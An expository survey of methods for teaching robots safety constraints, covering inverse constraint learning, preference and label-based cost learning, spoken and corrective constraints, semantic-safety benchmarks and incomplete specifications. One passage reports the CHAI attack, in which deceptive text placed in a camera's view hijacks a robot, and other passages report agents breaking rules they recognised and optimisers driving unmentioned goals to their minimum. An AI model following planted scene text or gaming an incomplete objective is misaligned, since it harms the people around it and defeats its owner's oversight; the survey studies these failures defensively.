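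Their own algorithm alternates between training a policy to collect as much reward as possible under the current constraint and choosing a new constraint that penalises the policy's behaviour as much as possible relative to the expert's. Training usually includes some random exploration, so the policy reaches every accessible part of the house. If the owner has only shown the robot how to get to the kitchen, forbidding the bathroom penalises the policy but not the owner's demonstrations, so the algorithm may choose that constraint.

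Demonstrations of several tasks reduce this error as long as the same constraint applies to all of them. If the owner also shows the robot how to fetch towels, the robot can infer that it is allowed in the bathroom. Kim, Swamy and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through walls but lost one point for each step inside one. With demonstrations of a single task, the algorithm inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Averaging ten constraints, each learned from a separate task, also failed. One constraint trained on all ten tasks together roughly reproduced the real walls.

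The experts in this test were reinforcement learning policies trained with the true constraint, so while the result shows that varied demonstrations help, it doesn't show that people would think to provide them.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues show that recovering a constraint exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and each expert must be able to earn a higher reward by violating the constraint. A grid of 100 cells with four possible moves in each would need 400 policies. They consider exact recovery too strong a goal and instead prove that enough demonstrations keep the average violation small if future tasks come from the same distribution as the demonstrated ones. This guarantee suits a robot that will carry more parcels along similar routes, but it doesn't cover an unfamiliar task, such as carrying a bowl of soup for the first time.

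Papadopoulos and Vouros describe two errors a robot can make when judging states that nobody demonstrated. Some methods estimate the probability that each step is safe and multiply the estimates together. If each of 100 steps has a 99% chance of being safe, the whole run has only a 37% chance, so the robot learns to avoid anything unfamiliar. The opposite error occurs when the expected reward of an uncertain state is so high that the robot enters it anyway. They propose an algorithm that scores each action separately and is meant to keep the scores of unfamiliar states below those of the nearest demonstrated ones. This lets a robot that has strayed look for a way back, but the algorithm still treats a lack of examples as a sign of danger.

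### Demonstrations teach the backward reachable tube

Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, show that inverse constraint learning recovers the set of states from which the demonstrator could no longer have avoided failure. Researchers had commonly assumed that it recovers the smaller failure set, such as the places where trees stand.

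The proof begins with two drivers who have the same goal. One has to avoid hitting trees, and the other has to avoid every state from which hitting a tree is inevitable. A driver who avoids hitting trees must also avoid those states, because entering one would lead to a crash. A driver who avoids those states also avoids hitting trees, because the states include the crashes themselves. The two drivers therefore have the same best policies, and safe demonstrations cannot reveal which rule a driver had in mind.

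The next step shows which of the two sets the algorithm picks. It starts without any constraint and trains a policy that includes some randomness, so this policy visits every state with at least a small probability. It then trains a classifier to tell the policy's states from the expert's. For each state s, the best possible classifier gives the score

ĉ(s) = log( ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s) )

where ρ is how often the policy or the expert visits the state. The expert never visits the tube, so inside it the denominator is zero and the score is infinite. Outside the tube, the expert visits every state at least occasionally and the score is finite. The states with an infinite score are therefore exactly the backward reachable tube.

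This result assumes a perfect learning algorithm and an expert who eventually visits every safe state. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that the second condition is hard to meet, but note that demonstrations of many tasks come closer to meeting it. The classifier cannot distinguish a safe state that nobody visits from an unsafe one. The first part of the proof is also exact only if disturbances are absent or always as bad as possible. Otherwise the tube includes states from which only an unusually strong gust causes a crash, and an expert who meets a milder gust can pass through them unharmed.

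Qadri and colleagues tested the result on a simulated car with three state variables, two for position and one for heading, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1. One version of the car could change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and a less agile version by only 0.7. Reinforcement learning policies with access to the obstacle's position supplied about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The researchers also computed the true tubes by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability on a grid of 200 points per variable. The learned constraints resembled these tubes, and the tube was larger for the less agile car. The researchers thought the constraints differed from the tubes in places because of gaps in the demonstrations.

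For the agile car, the tube was hardly larger than the obstacle. Qadri and colleagues think this explains why earlier researchers had not noticed the difference, since their studies commonly used agile systems.

The result also helps explain why the guarantee in Chou and colleagues' method covers so little. Their algorithm marks a state as forbidden only if it is forbidden under every consistent explanation. The failure set alone is always one of those explanations, so a state in the tube but outside the failure set is never marked as forbidden.

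The owner of the delivery robot could not calculate the safe set herself. If she can steer the robot safely, her demonstrations contain the same information, though it applies only to the robot she steered.

### Moving a learned constraint to another robot

Suppose the owner's old robot brakes at 1 m/s². At 2 m/s it needs 2 m to stop, so safe demonstrations never show it moving towards a wall at that speed from less than 2 m away. She then buys a robot that brakes at 4 m/s² and needs only 0.5 m. Under the constraint learned from the old robot, the new one must still keep 2 m away at 2 m/s. When it is 0.5 m from the wall, it may approach at no more than 1 m/s, although it could safely go twice as fast.

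The error is dangerous in the other direction. The margin learned from demonstrations with the stronger brakes is 0.5 m at 2 m/s. If a filter on the robot with weaker brakes starts braking at this margin, the robot hits the wall at about 1.7 m/s.

Engineers can avoid this crash by treating the learned constraint as a new failure set and then computing a safe set for the weaker robot's own brakes. Qadri and colleagues analyse transfer this way, by training a new policy for the new machine. They conclude that a constraint learned from a machine agile enough to avoid every failure transfers to a less agile one without excess caution.

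They expect some excess caution if the original machine was only moderately agile, but there is none in the braking example, where recomputing the safe set for the weaker robot gives exactly the 2 m it needs. More generally, if the two machines differ only in the strength of their actuators, the agile machine's tube lies inside the weaker machine's tube. A weaker machine that stays out of its own tube therefore also stays out of the agile machine's, so the learned constraint gives it nothing more to avoid. When the constraint comes from the weaker machine, recomputing does not remove the extra margin, because that margin is already part of what the new robot has to avoid.

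Qadri and colleagues suggest that researchers could collect demonstrations from machines with different dynamics and forbid only the states that every learned constraint forbids. This would remove most of the extra margin and leave something close to the failure set, from which engineers could compute a safe set for any robot. They leave the experiment to future work.

### Learning from comparisons

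Good demonstrations are hard to collect, and some people can judge driving better than they can drive. In preference-based methods, people compare two recorded runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) uses such comparisons to learn a cost function for constrained reinforcement learning. Each run is also labeled as safe or unsafe overall.

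The usual approach is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers run A to run B as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(Ĉ(A) − Ĉ(B)))

Here Ĉ is the learned total cost of a run. The lower A's cost is compared with B's, the more likely the person is to prefer A. The algorithm also has to learn how much cost is too much. Comparisons alone are not enough for this, because adding 100 to every cost leaves the probabilities unchanged. Li and colleagues fix the threshold at zero and use the safety labels to train the model to give safe runs a cost of zero or less and unsafe runs a positive cost.

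Even a model that gets every comparison and every label right can be wrong about whether a policy is within its budget, because the budget applies to the average cost. Suppose the budget is 25 and a robot's true cost is 10 in each of nine runs. In the tenth, it gets stuck against a shelf and the cost is 400. The average is 49, so the policy breaks the constraint. A learned model that assigns 10 to each of the nine runs and 60 to the tenth ranks them correctly and correctly labels only the tenth as unsafe. But the average of its estimates is 15, so the policy appears to be within budget.

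Li and colleagues argue that this error is likely in practice, because one collision often leads to others and produces a few runs with very high costs, whereas the Bradley-Terry model tends to spread costs symmetrically. They add a "dead zone" above the threshold, which trains the model to put unsafe runs well above zero instead of just above it. They tested it on simulated robots, including three navigation tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of test environments:

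| Task | Cost budget | True cost with the standard model | True cost with the dead zone | True cost when training used the real cost function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 20 | 27.0 | 18.5 | 20.7 |
| Push | 35 | 41.9 | 34.9 | 36.2 |
| Button | 40 | 50.8 | 37.5 | 38.3 |

The standard model exceeded the budget in five of the six robot tasks. Another method, which classified behaviour as either safe or unsafe, was too cautious. On the Goal task its cost was only 8.2, but it collected about a quarter as much reward as the dead-zone method.

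Somebody also has to set the width of the dead zone. On the Goal and Push tasks, a width of 1 worked best, 0.1 was too small to help much, and 2 made the robot overcautious. Li and colleagues also collect new labels during training and use them to adjust the width. Their method assumes that the feedback contains no mistakes or inconsistencies, which is a strong assumption when people are comparing long recordings.

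### Learning from labelled situations

Labels let people mark directly what they consider dangerous. An algorithm needs examples of danger to learn from, but collecting them should not require a robot to hit anyone. *Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses labels of "near-dangerous" states, which the robot would have to pass through before it could do harm. With the paper's system, SECURE, a person can move their arm around a stationary robot holding a cup of coffee to show which distances feel too close.

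SECURE trains a neural network h to be positive at states that people consider safe and negative at near-dangerous ones. While the robot works, SECURE samples possible actions from the task policy and keeps those for which h does not fall too quickly. This test is the control barrier function inequality with a learned h. SECURE then uses the average of the kept actions, or the nearest acceptable action if the average fails the test. Training doesn't prove that h is valid, so h remains a candidate barrier function, and Yang and colleagues claim only empirical assurance.

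In simulations where a car had to cross an area with 16 other moving cars, the filter cut the rate of dangerous events from 75.4% with a standard imitation method to 4.2%, while the success rate stayed about the same. The researchers then supplied the examples for a real robot that cut food with a knife next to a person's arm. The knife touched the arm in all ten runs with the standard method and in none with SECURE.

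They also ran a user study with twelve people to test whether non-roboticists could supply useful examples. Each participant guided the robot's arm by hand through five demonstrations of placing a cup of coffee on a table. The robot then replayed the movement and paused at four points, where the participant showed safe and unsafe positions for their own arm and safe and unsafe tilts of the cup. This took less than an hour and produced 2,500 safe and 2,500 near-dangerous states per person.

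In a second session, the participants reached for a book while the robot served the coffee. Yang and colleagues compared four versions of SECURE. They trained the task policy either on the participant's own data or on everyone's, and did the same for the safety filter. Each person saw every version three times and rated each run. The average ratings were:

| Data for the task policy | Data for the safety filter | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
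|---|---|---|---|---|
| own | own | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
| own | everyone's | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| everyone's | own | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| everyone's | everyone's | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Participants gave the highest ratings to a shared task policy with a personal safety filter, but none of the differences was statistically significant. All four versions used SECURE, so the study cannot show how much safer it made people feel. It does show that people with no robotics training can provide enough examples in an hour to train a robot they rate fairly well.

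People can label failures in camera images even when those failures have no obvious formula. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* replaces the hand-written failure set with labelled images. A neural network learns which images show a failure, such as a spill, and the method then approximates the value function V over a state also learned from images. The person only has to recognise a spill, and the method computes which earlier states make one unavoidable.

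This division of labour avoids part of the transfer problem, because a label such as "spilled" describes the failure itself and does not depend on how quickly the robot can stop. But the training images have to include some failures. That is acceptable for spilled sweets but not for injured people, for whom near-dangerous labels are the better choice. The images must also show the hazard clearly, even when the labels are correct. The colour-only filter in the wax experiment failed so often because its images hardly showed the hazard.

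### Labels, coverage and the choice of experts

Even with perfect labels, a learned constraint can make some errors at the boundary. Yang and colleagues tested SECURE on a simple simulated robot for which they had a correct barrier function. They used this function to label 800 safe and 800 unsafe states, trained their network on them, and tested the network on nine million others. It marked 1.9% of the safe states as unsafe and 4.1% of the unsafe states as safe.

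They also report that SECURE still performed well in simulation when up to half of the labels were wrong. This result is hard to interpret, because flipping half of all labels at random would leave no information about which states are unsafe. People's mistakes are also unlikely to be random. An owner who doesn't realise how far hot coffee can splash will mislabel the same kind of state every time, and collecting more labels from her will not correct the error.

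People have to provide examples of dangerous situations as well as ordinary ones, and the dangerous examples are harder to collect. When Yang and colleagues removed unsafe examples from the training data, SECURE still worked with two safe examples for every unsafe one in the car simulation, and with four in a task where an arm pushed a tall block. Beyond those ratios, the filter began to allow actions it should have blocked. An owner who wants to save time would therefore do less harm by skipping some of the safe examples, because a shortage of those mostly makes the filter block too much.

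Somebody also has to choose the people who provide the examples. In *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, Lin and Brown (2026) study comparisons from many people who share the same safety rules but have different goals. They model each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty K for every unsafe step. If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe run to any unsafe one, and a reward function learned from unlimited data also scores every safe run higher. For runs of 50 steps in which personal goals are worth at most one point per step, K has to exceed 100. Otherwise, somebody might prefer a run with an unsafe step because it serves their personal goal better.

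The learned reward also reflects people's aims besides safety. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks every run as that group would. The threshold in their theorem is at least half, and it can be close to 100% if the group is nearly indifferent between the runs that people disagree about. In one of their tests, the majority wanted a simulated robot to stand still, a minority wanted it to move fast, and the majority supplied ten times as much data. The learned reward ranked safe runs above unsafe ones, but it also gave too much credit for standing still. If a designer added this reward to a new delivery task, the robot would be safe but would tend to stand still instead of making deliveries.

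Lin and Brown's solution is to learn a set of skills from the comparisons and train the robot to combine them for a new task. Because each skill satisfies the shared safety rules, the designer does not have to separate safety from personal taste. In their experiments, the method greatly reduced safety costs compared with training on the task reward alone.

Lin and Brown's model assumes that people agree about what is unsafe, but the participants in the SECURE study did not entirely agree. With a filter trained on everyone's examples, one person felt that the robot was aiming the cup at their face, and another complained that it avoided them even from a large distance. Suppose a parent wants the robot to stay a metre away from a toddler, while a teenager is happy with ten centimetres. They agree only on the first ten centimetres, so the model would treat the other ninety as the parent's personal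 preference.

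## The view that people should add constraints while the system runs

Some constraints don't exist yet when a robot starts work. If somebody spills coffee in the hallway in the afternoon, the rules written and demonstrations recorded that morning won't cover the spill. Other constraints already exist but depend on things that only the people there know, such as which rug is expensive or how close a nervous visitor will let the robot come. Still others are temporary, and Santos and colleagues give the example of a warehouse area closed off with caution tape.

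People who hold this view want the robot's owner to add constraints as the need arises, either in ordinary language or by correcting the robot's movement. The owner then only has to recognise a hazard when she sees one, which is easier than listing every hazard in advance. Each new constraint adds to the set of failure states, and enforcement can work as before, with a filter that keeps the robot out of the enlarged set.

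### From a spoken instruction to a forbidden area

Santos and colleagues built such a system for a wheeled robot with a camera that records colour and depth. Mapping software supplies an initial failure set of walls and furniture, and a computer works out the safe set for it by Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. When the owner tells the robot not to drive over the rug, the system takes these steps:

1. An object detector, which is a neural network that matches images with text, receives the current camera image and all the owner's instructions so far. It draws a rectangle in the image around anything that matches.
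2. The software uses the depth measurements to project each rectangle onto the floor. It keeps only the parts within a set distance of the robot, because further away it could mistake free floor for part of the object.
3. It adds the projected patch B to the failure set F, so that the new failure set is F ∪ B.
4. It recomputes the value function V, starting from the previous V instead of from scratch. A new rug mostly changes V for states near the rug, so few values need much work.
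5. The filter switches to the new V.

Detection and recomputation run in the background, and the robot keeps driving with the old filter until the new one is ready. The detector receives every earlier instruction again with each image, so the owner can mention a rug before the robot has seen it.

The researchers compared four versions of the robot in two simulated rooms. The instruction was to avoid the free weights area in a home gym and to keep off the rug in a hallway. Two versions had only the map, and two also received the instruction at the start of the run. Within each pair, one had a safety filter and the other relied on its route planner, which heavily penalized any route through forbidden floor.

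| Information | Enforcement | Home gym | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| map | planner | crossed the workout area | drove over the rug |
| map | planner and filter | crossed the workout area | drove over the rug |
| map and instruction | planner | collided | slowed down, then drove over the rug |
| map and instruction | planner and filter | kept to all constraints | kept to all constraints |

In the third row, the planner had the rug on its map but still drove over it because it found no other route. The filter did better because V already contained the turns that would keep the robot off the rug. The filter had to intervene often, for 24% of the run in the gym and 62% in the hallway.

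In a test on a real robot, the instruction was to avoid an area surrounded by caution tape. With only a map, the robot cut through the area and reached its goal in 17.6 seconds. With the instruction and the filter, it went around the area and took 26.2 seconds. With the instruction but no filter, it planned a path around the tape and hit a physical obstacle. Each scene had one fixed start and one fixed goal, so the experiments show that the method can work but give little idea of how often it would fail in a variety of homes.

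### How the wording changed the forbidden area

Two people may describe the same constraint differently, so Santos and colleagues varied the wording and compared the inferred forbidden area with the true one. In the home gym, "floormat and weights" produced a forbidden area 0.83 times the true size. The vaguer phrase "exercise station" produced an area 4.04 times the true size, because the detector marked most of the room.

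The two errors have different consequences. An area 0.83 times the true size leaves out at least 17% of what the owner meant, and the filter does not protect that part. With the vague wording, at least three quarters of the forbidden floor is excess, which could leave the robot no way through the room. The owner would probably notice that the robot cannot cross the room sooner than she would notice that a strip of mat is unprotected.

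In the hallway, the size stayed close to correct whether the instruction included "carpet", "rug" or "expensive rug". This suggests that the detector works better on objects with ordinary names than on areas that people define by their use, although two scenes are too few to confirm this.

An inferred area can be the right size but in the wrong place. If the inferred and true areas are equally large but only half of each overlaps the other, the size ratio is 1, but the overlap is only a third of their combined area. Santos and colleagues found that the overlap was fairly low in both rooms. They attribute this to step 2, which leaves out distant parts of the object, and say it made little difference to the robot's behaviour because the robot relies mainly on what is nearby.

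The rectangles also introduce error, because a rectangle drawn around a round rug, or a rug at an angle to the camera, includes some bare floor. Santos and colleagues suggest tracing the object's outline instead. They also say future work should calibrate the detector, which would mean measuring how often it misses things and widening the forbidden area to compensate. Until then, the filter's guarantee applies to the area the detector found, which may not be the area the owner described.

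### Constraints that nobody retracts

Step 3 only adds to the forbidden area. If the owner moves the rug to the living room, the robot adds the new spot but keeps the old one. A workout area stays closed after the exercise has ended. If the detector mistakes a shadow for a coffee spill in a single image, that patch of floor stays forbidden. Over weeks, these areas could close off a doorway or remove the space the robot needs to turn round. This weakens the method's main selling point, which is that it can handle temporary constraints.

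The obvious remedy is to let the owner retract a constraint or give it an expiry time. But mishearing a retraction is worse than mishearing a new prohibition, because the robot may drive over the rug rather than just avoid floor it could have used. A designer could therefore have the robot accept additions immediately but ask for confirmation before removing any constraint, for example by showing the owner the area on a map.

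Retraction also makes it more important to control who can give instructions. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, describes an attack called CHAI, in which deceptive text placed in a scene hijacks a robot through its camera. If the system can only add prohibitions, a false sign could at worst stop the robot or block its way. If signs could also lift prohibitions, an attacker could send the robot into an area the owner had closed.

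### Whether the constraint arrives in time

A new constraint works only if the owner notices the hazard, the detector finds it, and the filter updates before the robot gets there. Santos and colleagues tested the timing by giving the home gym instruction 6, 9 or 12 seconds into the run. The update took 3 seconds. When the instruction came at 9 seconds, the version with a filter avoided the area, but the version without one slowed down and could not turn fast enough. At 12 seconds, it was too late for either version to avoid the area, and the filter could only steer the robot out as quickly as possible.

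A safety filter's guarantee may not hold when someone adds a constraint while the robot is running. The filter can guarantee safety only if the robot starts inside the safe set. A new constraint shrinks that set, so a robot that was inside it can end up outside, even if it obeyed every earlier constraint. It may then have no action that avoids the new hazard.

The owner has to speak early enough for the robot to update its filter and then stop. Suppose her delivery robot is moving at 1 m/s and can brake at 0.5 m/s². If she needs one second to give the instruction and the update takes three, the robot travels 4 m before the new filter is ready and needs another 1 m to stop. She therefore has to start speaking when the robot is still roughly 5 m from the spill, which may be longer than her hallway. At 0.5 m/s, 2.25 m would be enough.

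A designer could shorten the distance by making the robot brake as soon as it hears an instruction and wait for the update. The faster robot would then need about 2 m (1 m while the owner speaks and 1 m to stop). This works for a machine that can safely stand still, but not for an aeroplane in flight.

Santos and colleagues claim only that the robot can avoid violating a new constraint if the instruction comes early enough for the update. In their main experiments, the robot received the instruction at the start of the run. This works for a rug or a taped-off area, though the robot still adds the area only once it is close enough for step 2. It doesn't work for a glass that somebody drops in front of the robot. To catch such hazards, the owner would have to keep watching, which takes up much of the time the robot was supposed to save.

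### Learning from the direction of a correction

Some constraints are hard to put into words even when the hazard is obvious. For example, a person may find it easier to nudge a robot arm away from a table edge than to explain how close is too close. *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns a constraint from such nudges. The method uses only the direction of each nudge, so the person does not have to judge how far the robot should move.

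The robot uses model predictive control, which means that it plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. Its constraint is a weighted sum of features, such as functions of the gripper's position:

g(plan) = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θᵣφᵣ ≤ 0

Engineers choose the features φ, and the robot has to learn the r weights θ. It starts with a large box of possible weights. Each correction rules out part of the box on two grounds. The method assumes that people correct a robot before it has broken the constraint, so any weights that would already forbid the current plan must be wrong. It also assumes that the correction improves the plan according to the penalty

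B = J − γ ln(−g)

where J is the cost of the task, −g is the safety margin and γ sets the importance of the margin. The logarithm makes a small margin very costly, in line with the assumption that people care more about safety as the robot gets closer to danger.

For example, suppose the owner wants the robot to stay at least d metres from a vase, and she pushes it away when it is 1 m from the vase. The robot can infer that d is less than 1 m, because otherwise she would have pushed too late. If moving away makes the task harder by c per metre, the push improves the plan only if γ/(1 − d) is at least c. With γ/c = 0.4 m, d must be at least 0.6 m, so a single push narrows d to between 0.6 m and 1 m.

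When there are several weights, each correction cuts the remaining region with flat surfaces. The robot makes its next plan using the weights at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the region, which guarantees that the next correction removes at least 1/r of the region's volume, whichever direction the person chooses.

Xie and colleagues tested the method with simulated corrections on a two-link arm that had to reach a target past obstacles and through a narrow corridor. The arm learned a constraint with five weights within 25 to 30 corrections, compared with the 69 given by their worst-case formula. On a simpler pendulum task, the method needed about 12 corrections on average, while a method that also used the size of each correction needed about 240. The simulated corrections came from the same penalty B that the algorithm assumes, so these figures apply to a person who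 behaves exactly as the theory says.

Fifteen university students then taught three tasks. In two computer games, they used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate and a robot arm through a slot. In the third task, they pushed a real robot arm by hand to teach it to pour water into a sink while moving.

| Task | Trials per person | Successful trials | Average corrections in a successful trial |
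|---|---|---|---|
| Drone game | 10 | 89.3% | 15.7 |
| Arm game | 10 | 89.3% | 16.5 |
| Real arm | 5 | 84.0% | 6.9 |

These are good results for people who were new to the study, and a few dozen corrections is little work. But mistakes in the games had no real consequences. The drone and the simulated arm hit things while they were learning, and participants could reset the game with a key. For the real arm, the researchers sealed the watering pot's nozzle until the participant was satisfied. The study is therefore better evidence for teaching constraints in rehearsal than during real work.

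Most of the failures came from wrong corrections. If a participant pressed "up" when the drone needed to go down, the algorithm could cut out the right weights, and no later correction could bring them back. Xie and colleagues propose making each cut less strict or screening out corrections that look like mistakes.

The method can sometimes detect that it cannot learn the constraint. If the right weights lie outside the initial box, its estimates drift towards the edge and the algorithm reports a failure. In a test where the box was too small, it stopped after seven corrections. An engineer would then know to enlarge the box, whereas a system that learned the nearest wrong constraint would give no warning.

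The learned constraints also covered only the places where people had corrected the drone. All the targets in the drone game were above the gate, so the drone kept drifting upwards and participants mainly corrected it near the top edge. The average learned constraint matched the top edge but missed the bottom one. Xie and colleagues say that the drone would fail if its target were below the gate. A person watching it repeatedly fly through safely would have had no reason to suspect this.

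### Robots that recognise hazards themselves

The owner would have less to watch for if the robot could recognise hazards without her help. Large language and vision models have learned from text and images that knives are sharp and stoves are hot. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses the term semantic safety for common-sense constraints, which are too numerous to list. For instance, a robot should not put a soft toy on a hot stove or serve peanuts to someone with a nut allergy.

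In their ASIMOV benchmark, a model is told about or shown a situation and judges whether a given instruction is undesirable. In one question, a robot chef is told to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The score is the share of answers that agree with human judgements. The researchers also tested robot constitutions, sets of plain-language rules that a designer puts at the start of the model's prompt. They had models write rules from images of hazards and from hospital injury reports, then revise the rules to allow for exceptions. Revision raised one constitution's agreement from 68.7% to 80.6%, and the best constitution reached 84.3%, higher than those written by people.

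This gives the owner a starting point she can adapt. Sermanet and colleagues do not recommend one constitution for every robot, because laws and customs differ, and they value written rules partly because people can read and change them. But even the best score means disagreeing with people in about one case in six, and a model that judges an instruction correctly may still fail to act on its judgement.

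A later version of the benchmark is closer to what happens when an owner gives a robot a new rule. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a constraint, such as a limit of 10 kg per arm, and a picture of several objects. The model had to point to the objects that the robot could handle, and it failed if it pointed to any that broke the rule. Across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in September 2025, the failure rate ranged from 38.6% to 75%.

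The leading models did much better when they only had to recognise a danger from a written description, averaging 92.3% accuracy. With videos, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40 for GPT-5. Jindal and colleagues also asked models to identify the last moment at which a robot could have prevented an injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by up to 0.75 seconds on average, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 75 cm.

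Training can reduce these errors. Jindal and colleagues trained a robotics model on 200 examples of listing every object and checking each against the rule. It then broke fewer constraints than any other model they tested. Newer models have improved too. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that Google's latest robot reasoning model outperforms its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. In their tests, it stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and resumed work once the area was clear.

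Google has also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for models that direct a robot through several steps. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, the model must refuse tasks that break its operating constraints, stop the robot in an emergency, keep it from attempting tasks it cannot do, and ask a person for help when an instruction or scene is unclear. Asking for help would let the owner watch the robot less, provided that the model can tell when it is unsure.

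An agent can recognise a constraint and still break it. *When the World Is the Test Suite* reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks the recorded movements of simulated robots against safety rules. Robots that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks behaved unsafely in 18% to 28% of runs. In simulated household tasks, 38% to 56% of successful runs broke at least one rule. The same survey describes an agent that reasoned explicitly about obstacles and then made plans that ignored them, much like the planner that had the rug on its map.

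A filter can close this gap when engineers can turn a constraint into a failure set, but some household hazards require the robot to act as well as avoid danger. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) points out that rules which block unsafe actions often just stop the task. A robot that finds a pan burning on the stove has to turn off the heat, and blocking its next movement would leave the pan burning. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes IS-Bench, which tests whether models can respond to such hazards, using 388 risks in 161 household scenarios. Asking the models to reason about safety made them safer, but they completed fewer tasks.

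Google does not yet treat its own model as a substitute for established safety equipment. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids customers to use the model for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone or damage property. Read strictly, this would rule out a house where the robot could damage an expensive rug.

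## The view that every written specification is incomplete

Written rules, demonstrations and spoken corrections can all leave out a hazard that nobody thought of. An owner who writes rules for her delivery robot pictures particular situations, such as the hallway on a dry day, and checks that the rules work there. If she never pictured a wet floor, her rules will not mention one, and a conventional safety filter will let the robot drive across it. People who hold this view think the filter should not treat her silence as permission, because she never decided that a wet floor was acceptable.

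*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument about reward functions. In its example, an engineer expects her robot to meet grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so the robot may drive straight into it. The paper concludes that a reward function is only evidence of what the designer wants, and that a robot should interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind. The same reasoning applies to a list of forbidden states.

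### How a correct constraint can increase the harm

In this invented example, a delivery robot can reach the kitchen by three routes. Driving over the rug takes 8 seconds and does 1 unit of harm, driving over a wet floor takes 9 seconds and does 5 units, and driving over clear floor takes 12 seconds and does none. The robot always takes the fastest route that its rules allow.

| What the owner has forbidden | Route | Time | Harm |
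|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | rug | 8 s | 1 |
| the rug | wet floor | 9 s | 5 |
| the wet floor | rug | 8 s | 1 |
| both | clear floor | 12 s | 0 |

The rule against the rug is correct, since the owner does want the robot to keep off it. The filter enforces the rule perfectly, and a recording of the run shows no violation. The harm still rises from 1 to 5, because the robot takes the next fastest route instead, which happens to be worse.

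An owner can therefore make things worse by correcting an omission, which is a problem for anyone who plans to improve a specification by adding a rule after each mishap. The owner in the example would find dirt on the rug, forbid the robot to cross the rug, and only learn about the wet floor after the robot had done five times as much harm there. If the wet route took 13 seconds instead of 9, the rule against the rug would be enough, since the robot would choose the clear floor. The effect of a rule depends on what the robot does instead, which the owner may not know when she writes the rule.

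The example shows only that this can happen. Finding out how often it does would require records from deployed machines, such as road vehicles.

### Optimisation at the expense of what nobody mentioned

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more general version of the problem. In its model, the state of the world consists of L attributes that a person cares about, and she is better off whenever any of them rises. A physical limit prevents all of them from being high at once. She can name only J of these attributes, where J is smaller than L, and gives a robot an objective that depends on those alone. The robot then keeps increasing the value of this objective.

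Their first theorem is that when a robot settles on a final state, every attribute the person left out has the lowest value it can take. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute she named. That would increase the robot's score, so the state could not have been final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. The company that runs it cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Its utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The best result is 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the company names only revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 of each named attribute and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1.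 In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, the company's utility rose at first and fell later, so an early test would have looked encouraging.

Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the loss has no limit. The first is that any sufficiently large change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns are enough to ensure under some further assumptions. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. When both hold, the robot eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, whatever algorithm it uses and whichever attributes she chose to mention.

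These results are about rewards, but constraints fit into the same model. A rule that an attribute must not fall below some level raises that attribute's minimum. The first theorem then implies that the robot will push the protected attribute down to the permitted level. The second theorem still applies if any attribute without such a rule can fall far enough.

In the recommendation example, the company could add a rule that diversity must be at least 5. Diversity would settle at exactly 5, revenue and engagement quality at about 6.1 each, and well-being at zero. The total would be about 17.2, better than 14.1 but still short of 20. The partial constraint helps here, unlike the rule against the rug, because well-being was already at its minimum. In the hallway, the robot had not yet touched the wet floor, so the new rule could still cause harm.

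The theorems depend on the assumption that lowering any attribute the specification doesn't mention frees resources for the ones it does. They apply less well to a machine with a small, finite task. A delivery robot is finished when the parcel arrives, and breaking a vase doesn't help it unless the vase is in the way. The assumption is more realistic for a robot whose designer keeps training it to save time, because most precautions take time.

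Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the robot keeps every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was. Any gain in the named attributes is then a real gain for the person. This in effect forbids all side effects she has not approved. They warn that this is hard to implement, because the robot would have to avoid affecting a large and unknown set of attributes.

### Cost functions with something missing

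*Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) gives a very small example of an omission that training cannot correct. In its constrained reinforcement learning setup, agents practise in a learned simulator that has to predict each action's cost as well as its reward.

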